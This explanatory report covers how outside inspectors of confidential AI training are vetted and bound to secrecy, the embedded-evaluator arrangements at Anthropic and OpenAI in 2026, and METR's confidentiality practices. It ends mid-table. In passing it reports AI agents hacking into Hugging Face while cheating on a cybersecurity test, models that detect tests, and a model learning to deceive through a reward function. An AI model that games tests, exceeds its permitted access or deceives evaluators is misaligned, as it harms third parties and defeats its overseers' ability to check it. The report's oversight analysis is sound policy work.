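# Who can be trusted to inspect confidential AI training: vetting, liability and the revolving door

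## What inspectors of AI training see, and how secrets can leave with them

In an inspection of AI training, people outside the company check how it produced a model, rather than test what the finished model can do. Interest in such inspections comes partly from proposals to regulate how developers build AI systems. For example, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes enforceable ceilings on how much agency developers may build in, where agency is roughly the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. The inspector's evidence is the training recipe, meaning the model's data mixture, training environments, reward functions, settings and order of steps. But much of a recipe is a trade secret: it has value because rivals do not know it, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

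Suppose a law lets a company build narrow tools, such as a program that answers questions about contracts, but forbids it to train autonomous agents. The company says it has complied. An inspector (here, anyone outside the developer who gets confidential access to check its training) could start by testing the product, but the company may have other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors find the flagship system well controlled and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Tests may also mislead, because evaluators lack reliable methods for testing models that can detect a test (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). So someone has to read the reinforcement-learning environments, the reward functions and the training logs.

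### What the inspector has to read

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks inside a software environment, and a reward function scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Whether this produces an agent depends on the kind of task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally distinguish agentic training from the older, single-turn training of language models. In single-turn training, an episode is one prompt and one answer, so the number of steps, called the horizon T, is 1. The model can only write text, and training maximises the expected score r(a) of the answer a. In agentic training, T is greater than 1, and the model sees only part of its surroundings but can act on them as well as write, for instance by calling a search tool. Training maximises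 the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), where R scores the action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Inspectors can read most of this in the code. The environment sets how many steps an episode can last and which tools the model has, and the reward function shows what earned points. An environment with a web browser, a limit of a hundred steps and a reward for finishing an errand is strong evidence of agent training. Intermediate cases are harder to classify, such as a coding tool that runs its own tests and tries again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes narrow agents, such as a system that drives a car, which designers confine by limiting their training data and possible actions. To judge where a system falls in this range, an inspector needs to see all its environments, including the simple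 ones. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a small model on text games with two rooms and three objects. Its success rate in games with eight rooms and twelve objects, which it had not trained on, rose from 3% to 27%. Text games differ greatly from office work, but the result suggests that simple environments can teach general habits of acting.

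Inspectors can use logs to check whether the developer really used the environments it disclosed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how a team audited its own training. For each session, the team extracted a record of every tool result, reward and error, along with the reason the session ended. One audit round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments, and the team ran a round every one to three days. It relied on automated searches, then rebuilt by hand or script what the model had produced in the three best sessions of each environment. An outsider would also have to work with search tools and samples. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors who see only samples of the logs can miss a training run that the company never disclosed. To detect such a run, they need an account of where the company's computing power went.

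Developers can also make agents without reinforcement learning. *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded sequences of steps from another model. A developer could copy an existing agent's behaviour this way without building any environments, so the inspector has to know whether the training data contain such recordings.

The inspector does not need everything. A plausible division for the no-agents rule looks like this:

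| Part of the recipe | What the inspector needs | What the developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Step limits, available tools, range of tasks | The content of most individual tasks |
| Reward functions | What earns reward, and at which point | Exact weights and thresholds |
| Training logs | Searchable records of all runs, with computing totals | Full text of sessions outside a sample |
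| Data mixture | Whether it includes demonstrations of tool use or multi-step work | Sources, filtering methods, exact proportions |
| Settings | Proof that the disclosed code is the code that ran | Learning algorithm and tuning values |
| Order of steps | A complete list of training stages | The length and tuning of each stage |

The right-hand column contains much of what a rival would want. Wang and Ammanabrolu spend much of their paper on such questions, including which learning algorithm to use and how to split a fixed budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The left-hand column is also valuable. In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. A competitor would learn where to invest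 from a list of the environments a leading developer bought or built, even if the list included no task content.

Scher suggests that an AI system could reduce this exposure further by screening a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and passing on only findings about compliance, so that no human inspector sees proprietary detail. He notes that outsiders would have to be able to verify that the screening happens every time it should, and that the system would have to be competent and resistant to manipulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes having human inspectors read code as technically undemanding and feasible within one to two years, at some risk to privacy and security. Inspections will therefore probably rely on human readers for now.

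### Why wider access helps the inspector and exposes the developer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy of how much outsiders get to see. It separates access to the model, information about the model and time, then combines them into three levels. The taxonomy was written for tests of dangerous capabilities under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code explains "appropriate" only through broad standards, such as "best practice" and "the state of the art", and does not specify what access those standards require.

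At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access, so they can send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning. They can also try versions without safety training, and they learn which topics the developer excluded from the training data and which domains its fine-tuning covered. AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each word. They also get fuller descriptions of the developer's internal tests. At AL3, they get white-box access to the model's internal activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training datasets and an account of how the developer curated them. Evaluators have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

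The case for moving up the levels is that it reduces false negatives, meaning real dangers that the evaluator misses. An evaluator cannot test every prompt a user might type, and Charnock and colleagues cite work in which methods that work on a model's internals exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. The same applies to inspecting training. An inspector who has only a signed statement from the company can find little more than contradictions on paper. Samples of logs also reveal sloppiness and cherry-picking, and complete logs matched against computing records make it hard to hide a large training run.

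Each increase in an inspector's access also exposes more of the developer's secrets, sometimes through the same data that helps the inspection. With word probabilities, an evaluator can estimate a model's abilities more accurately from fewer trials, but a skilled person can also work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Detailed information about datasets helps an evaluator anticipate what a model has learned, but it would also help a competitor replicate the curation.

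An inspector checking the no-agents rule would need to see more than developers now show. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. Even their most generous tier for training data, which includes controlled queries of the datasets, has no entry for reward functions or reinforcement-learning environments. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on practice among its member companies, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting intellectual property "such as training data and model weights". A developer can follow that advice and still allow a serious test of a model's behaviour, but the advice is much harder to reconcile with an inspection of the training itself.

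Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards already used in other industries can manage the security risks. That seems right for files and accounts but is less convincing for what people remember. The same paper notes that evaluators who work for several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

### Four ways a secret can leave

The most ordinary way for a secret to leak is through a careless remark or report. An inspector might explain over dinner why the work was interesting, or a published finding might describe a reward function in more detail than the conclusion required. The remedy is to train inspectors and redact what they publish. An independent party needs to settle disputes over redactions, because a developer with the last word on what counts as confidential could also remove criticism.

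Outsiders may also steal the material from the inspector's systems, through a hacked laptop or a copied folder. Security controls against this include reading rooms at the developer's offices, monitored devices that the developer issues, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which file. The best controls leave nothing on the inspector's systems to steal. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, would let an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports trials only on small systems outside production. The same paper reports that at least two frontier AI companies have lost research secrets to theft. An inspector who keeps copies gives thieves a second target, quite possibly one less secure than the developer.

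Inspectors may also disclose secrets deliberately, whether to sell them, to spy for a state or because they believe the public ought to know. Vetting, which ranges from references and declarations of interests to a government security clearance, is meant to keep such people out, and penalties are meant to deter those who get in. Neither is very precise. Scher mentions that the CIA and NSA require all their personnel to take polygraph tests although scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. Penalties depend on tracing the leak, which is feasible for a downloaded file but very difficult for something said over the phone.

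Residual knowledge is what a person remembers and can use after returning every document, and inspectors take it with them when they change jobs. The usual protection against leaks is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person or firm to reveal or use specified information. An NDA can cover residual knowledge, but a former inspector can use what they remember without revealing where it came from. Even a few settings can be useful. When Wang and Ammanabrolu let a model make 40 tool calls per software task instead of 10, and write longer responses, its success rate rose from 3% to 22%. Those figures are public and the model was small, but someone who had seen the equivalent settings for a frontier model could suggest them at a new employer's planning meeting, and colleagues would take them for a competent engineer's idea for an experiment. The old employer would not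 learn of it, and if it did, it would have to prove that the idea came from the inspection and not from general skill or the published literature.

Knowing a developer's failures may be even more valuable than knowing its settings. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then scale poorly. A person who knows which ideas a leading developer tried at full scale and dropped can save a rival expensive runs just by showing no enthusiasm for those ideas, and an NDA can hardly be enforced against that.

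The tool for dealing with residual knowledge is therefore a cooling-off period, a set time after leaving a role during which a person may not take certain other jobs. The knowledge goes stale in the meantime, though how long that takes is uncertain. Scher puts the open-source community perhaps several months behind the frontier, which would suggest that a year outlasts many secrets, though surely not all. The field is also small. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, so an inspector barred from AI companies loses most of the obvious employers, and good candidates may refuse the job. Trade-secret and employment law determine whether such a bar would hold up against a departing employee. A cooling-off period also does not help when an inspector stays in the same job and goes on to inspect a rival's model. That case calls for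 information barriers, which are rules and technical controls that keep one client's material from colleagues working on another's.

### The revolving door and the candidates

The revolving door is the movement of staff between inspecting bodies and the companies they inspect, or those companies' rivals. It can do two kinds of harm, though people often discuss it as one problem. Leakage happens after an inspector leaves, when a rival gains from what the inspector saw, at the developer's expense. Leniency happens while an inspector is still in the job and hopes to be hired by the company under inspection. This harms the public, and the developer has no reason to complain.

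Leniency would be hard to spot in the no-agents case because the verdict depends so much on judgement. An inspector who wants to work for the company can decide that a forty-step coding environment belongs to a narrow tool, and give plausible reasons. Confidentiality duties don't prevent this, and a ban on joining rivals might make it worse by leaving the inspected company as the most attractive employer still available. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods and public registers of conflicts of interest to reduce bias from familiarity and self-interest, but concedes that long waits may be impractical with so few experts. As a fallback, it suggests using recent company employees as subcontractors on narrow technical questions and keeping them out of the lead role. This limits their influence over the verdict more than it limits what they learn.

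Inspectors could come from four groups. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have already received non-public details of safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Audit firms have long experience of reading clients' confidential records, but would have to hire or subcontract most of the AI expertise. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do autonomously, have that expertise but recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the developers. Academics can bring specialist knowledge that the others lack, but their careers depend on publishing, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. Inspectors from any group could visit for a few weeks or work inside the developer for longer, as in the embedded arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2026.

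## Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let inspectors work inside them much as employees do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first promise on 12 September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable, and that outsiders should be able to verify this. He therefore committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cited the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

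Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed giving evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the proposal, evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, replied that his company would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

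Both pledges followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their experience shows what an inspector loses without continuing access. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They also had far more material than they could read. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

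OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An evaluator that depends on the company for its next invitation has a reason to be lenient, even if everyone on the team is scrupulous and nobody hopes for a job there.

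### The open letter and the White House accord

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, and by October more than 200 had signed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's conditions on independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. The signatories also asked for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

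Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". One of the measures is independent evaluation, but the accord does not specify how companies should carry it out, so they describe the commitment differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An OpenAI blog post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, describes an agreement to independent assessments of the company's safety controls. A company could satisfy either description without giving anyone employee-level access, so the accord commits companies to much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

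### Accenture's Faculty as the first choice

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on the day the open letter appeared. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

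The choice seems inconsistent with the letter. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Payment alone would not breach the letter's conditions if it did not depend on the findings, but the joint business group appears to, because it is other commercial business and, on any ordinary reading, significant. A harsh report from Faculty could damage a product that its parent company helps to sell.

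Anthropic's main defence was that the work was too important to wait for a better funding system. It argued that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has wider experience than smaller evaluators of how businesses and governments use AI, and it is large enough that it need not depend on Anthropic's fees. Neither advantage addresses the letter's condition, which is about conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, later told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is why the conflict matters.

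Choosing Accenture raises a separate problem of secrecy. The partnership is non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as expecting Accenture to do similar work for other AI developers. Accenture also advises many companies that use AI. It would need strong internal information barriers to keep Anthropic's methods from staff who work for these other clients.

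David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned whether METR, the obvious alternative to Accenture, is independent, given its links to Anthropic employees and to investors in the company. According to METR, neither AI companies nor the executives who run them fund its work, and Anthropic said in September that METR would use its own money for any embedded work. METR therefore has a better answer than Accenture to the letter's point about commercial business, but personal ties are harder to rule out in a field this small.

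### The October contract talks

The promise of publication without editorial control soon conflicted with the companies' wish to protect their methods. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the discussions said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. These accounts are anonymous, and Anthropic disputed that they accurately described all of its discussions.

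The same people said the companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The talks covered at least two possible safeguards. Company employees could watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen or copying a file, but cannot stop the evaluator from remembering what they learned. Observation can also hinder the inspection, because a researcher who knows of a problem with a training run may not mention it in front of a colleague, and the observer learns which lines of inquiry the evaluators are following. In October, METR proposed that developers instead allow private interviews with staff.

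The ban on simultaneous work is easier to justify. It reduces the risk of inadvertent leaks between companies and barely hinders the inspection if the evaluating organisation has enough people. But it gives no protection once the first assignment ends, and it would shrink an already small supply of evaluators if it bound whole organisations. Neither company appears to have insisted on an organisation-wide ban in the agreements that followed, since METR is now working with both.

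Another difficulty is that the same information can be both a secret and evidence. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if an evaluator finds that a model learned to deceive because a reward function gave high scores to results that looked correct, the most persuasive evidence is the reward function itself, which a rival would also like to read.

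Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If OpenAI keeps to this position, it will have given up a power it held under the contracts excerpted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required outside testers to submit publications for its written approval.

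### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a METR team. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

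Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. This limit is sensible for an inspection of training, because the environments, rewards and logs matter far more than the network's design.

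The team works under binding agreements and behind an information barrier that excludes even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. In return, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

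These terms come close to the September pledge, but for now they apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- Those in the third have employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

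SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights.

The tiers are a kind of vetting by track record. A company can reasonably want to see how an organisation handles a small secret before sharing a large one, and that experience may be more informative than references or a declaration of interests. But Anthropic reads an evaluator's first reports before deciding whether to promote it, so an evaluator that wants the third tier has a reason to make those reports agreeable. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by publishing its criteria for promotion and limiting them to competence and the handling of confidential material.

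### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, quotes at length from OpenAI's announcement and from the one by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The assessors' tasks differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
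|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
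| Goodfire | Analyse the insides of models to monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The material on offer is sensitive. OpenAI lists source code, training data and model checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Apollo will test four claims, first that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. To test that claim, its team will see relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement-learning runs, the rewards, and the model's written reasoning where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The team can also query intermediate checkpoints. This access goes well beyond what developers have usually disclosed and includes several of the items an inspector of training would need.

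The scope is much narrower than the material. METR will set its own priorities and experiments, but only within one training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its post that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Under a no-agents rule, limiting inspectors to one agreed run would be disabling, because they could not search for undisclosed runs.

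Goodfire has a different role, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that turns down such an offer values its independence, but the prospect of being bought by the company it assesses creates the same temptation as a possible job does for an individual, on a much larger scale.

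#### Who joins the team and whom it can interview

In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Some approval is hard to avoid when people will read valuable source code, and companies also vet their own employees. But an approval power with no stated grounds would also let OpenAI reject a known critic. If the contracts allowed refusals only for security concerns and conflicts of interest, and let the assessor publish the number of refusals, OpenAI could protect its secrets without choosing who assesses it.

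OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo's team may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's own descriptions of the assessors' access support her reading, because they list conversations with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire. Von Arx also noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

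OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. That helps when assessors already know what they are missing, such as when a document names the engineer who built an environment, but it helps less when they don't. Von Arx points out that employees tell evaluators in interviews what they are missing, and an employee with that kind of knowledge would now have to let the company know before passing it on.

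#### What the assessors may see and publish

Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes a finding.

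The rule is valuable but hard to enforce. Most of the damaging evidence about a training run is also confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give a permitted reason for removing it. As protection, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them, and it can report questions it was unable to assess. Readers might then learn that Apollo reached a worrying conclusion and that the evidence is missing. They would have to take Apollo's word for it, and if OpenAI disputed the finding, nobody else could check the evidence.

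Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule gives OpenAI a say over the evidence it is least likely to volunteer. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a training run, and no document records it, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something. There are still good reasons for such a rule. Employees may be wrong or know only part of a project, and a careless remark about a reward function could give away a secret. OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution, since California sued it in the week of the announcement over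 what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents.

#### What happens after the work ends

The companies mainly feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, yet neither company's 2026 terms, as reported in the press, include a cooling-off period or any other limit on where evaluators work next. The full contracts may include such a limit, but outsiders might not know, since under the 2025 excerpts of OpenAI's agreement, its terms are confidential.

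Those excerpts rely entirely on secrecy and do not restrict later employment. The testing organisation must keep confidential any "information, materials or knowledge" it gains and may use it only for its work for OpenAI. In one excerpt, these duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. The same excerpt exempts ideas that the organisation develops independently, but only if the people who developed them never had access to OpenAI's secrets, so the exemption does not cover the later ideas of an evaluator who had access.

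On paper, this promise covers residual knowledge quite well. But a breach would be hard to detect, and the promise comes from the organisation rather than the individual evaluator. If an evaluator left for a rival, OpenAI would have to rely on whatever that person had signed, or on trade-secret law. A cooling-off period would address the fear more directly than an observer in the room.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

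Before the November announcement, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Mowshowitz reports that the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders, and he leaves open whether that was justified. The three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators.

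The researchers say the problem is that OpenAI retreated from its promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues why those negotiations were happening at all, and got no good answer. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. All three argue that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants to.

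Both accounts could be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the company is going back on its word. No public evidence settles whether these three employees broke such a rule. Dismissed employees have reasons to think badly of their former employer, but the complaints the three made about scope match OpenAI's own announcement.

For embedded evaluation, the dismissals' likely effect on the remaining staff matters more than who was right. Mowshowitz expects them to discourage people from talking to outsiders, which seems plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds. An employee deciding how frankly to answer an assessor now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information and outside collaborators, so it is safer to say less when it is unclear what may be shared. A written rule that employees may tell an embedded evaluator anything within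 the agreed scope, without risk of discipline, would remove much of that doubt. It would add little risk for OpenAI, since the evaluators are already bound to secrecy.

### Whether the inspected companies are vetting their own inspectors

Critics point out that under these terms the company chooses the evaluating organisation, may approve its staff, decides which employees it meets and sets the scope of its questions. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave the final say on much of this to OpenAI. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded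 evaluator's main function.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns so the industry can develop good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Her description of the material is fair. Some critics also accept the agreements as a worthwhile start. Nathan Calvin called them reasonable collaborations, although he thought METR's scope was extremely narrow.

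The lack of standards is a weak explanation for the narrow scope. Anthropic also noted the lack of standards in September, yet a month later it gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. OpenAI had also worked with METR before and could have started with them. A better argument for OpenAI is that it is running four pilots at once, with organisations whose security it may know less well. A short first assignment limits the damage if one of them proves careless. If that is the reason, the second round should include private interviews, internal messages and more than one training run.

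The critics' case also applies to Anthropic, in a milder form. Its terms for METR are much more generous, but Anthropic chose METR, wrote the tiers and picked a business partner as its first evaluator. Nothing obliges it to keep an evaluator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI. A law could make the access permanent and let a body outside the companies select and vet evaluators, a power both companies have so far kept.

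## How METR, a non-profit evaluator, guards developers' secrets

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company relies on it to keep secrets from the other. Contracts can require this, but secrecy also depends on whom METR hires, how its staff talk and how it runs its computers. In February 2026 METR published an outline of its precautions, which mainly address leaks through conversation and computer systems. METR notes that limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from insiders.

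### From hiring to the project team

METR runs background and reference checks when it hires. These can reveal a false CV or a past breach of trust, so they offer some protection against people who intend to leak. They do little to stop someone with a clean record who decides to leak after joining, either on their own or because a rival approaches them.

New staff then get one-to-one confidentiality training, which includes live mock questioning on sensitive subjects. Practice helps because a natural answer can reveal a secret. For example, if an employee denies having access to four companies' unreleased models but won't discuss a fifth, the listener could infer that METR has access to the fifth company's. METR therefore gives staff standard replies and a list of easy mistakes, such as naming something sensitive in a calendar entry that appears on the display outside a meeting room, or forecasting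 on a public prediction market about a topic they may know about from work.

METR staff may compare companies' published policies or METR's findings about particular models. But they should avoid saying that no company is close to some capability, because this might reflect what they know about unreleased models. An inspector of training would need to be just as careful, since a casual "nobody trains on tasks like that" would reveal something about every developer the inspector has visited.

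METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so staff don't have to remember it. Staff cannot share a document externally without marking it for that purpose, and METR controls channel membership centrally. These measures help prevent accidental leaks, but they would not stop an insider from telling someone else what is in a document they are entitled to open.

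At METR's strictest level of secrecy, only the researchers directly involved know which developer supplied an unreleased model, what it can do and when the evaluation will happen. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in a conversation know the real name. Only they can run the model and read its output. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its testing software that only these researchers can open.

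Limiting access to the project team is probably METR's most useful measure, because it reduces the number of people who could accidentally reveal a secret, sell it or lose it to a hacker. It also limits how many developers' secrets any one person takes with them when they leave. Such limits are harder to maintain in a small organisation. METR's website listed about 25 technical staff in November 2026, and its team at Anthropic alone has six people. Codenames would protect a training recipe less well than a model. They hide whose recipe it is, but a rival who overheard the details of a reward function could use them without knowing their source.

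Staff can report accidental disclosures in a dedicated Slack channel. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle confidential material carefully. That should encourage honest people to admit mistakes, though someone who leaks on purpose will not report it. Reporting matters because a developer can only respond to a leak it knows about.

METR guards against theft by requiring logins that resist phishing and restricting most services to approved devices. It also limits which programs can run on its computers, logs activity and uses software to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. External experts advise on these controls, and METR tests its security at least once a year. The controls contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant examines the design of an organisation's controls on a single date. A Type II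 report would also cover how well the controls worked over several months.

#### What happens when staff leave

METR withdraws access from people who no longer need it, so a departing researcher should lose every account and document. But its published outline has no cooling-off period or other rule about where former staff may work. The published system therefore does least to prevent leaks of what former staff remember.

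Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR competes directly with frontier AI companies for staff because it needs people who can follow safety arguments that increasingly depend on details of how those companies trained their models. METR could adopt a cooling-off period and pay departing staff during it, but it already struggles to match AI companies' pay.

### The stolen key and the exposed database

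Attackers targeted METR's computer systems twice in 2026. In August, METR published an account of both incidents, which also describes its four classes of data (METR, 2026). The most sensitive class includes information about training processes, so an inspector's notes on environments and reward functions would presumably belong there too.

| Class | What it contains | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
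| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has released | Already public |
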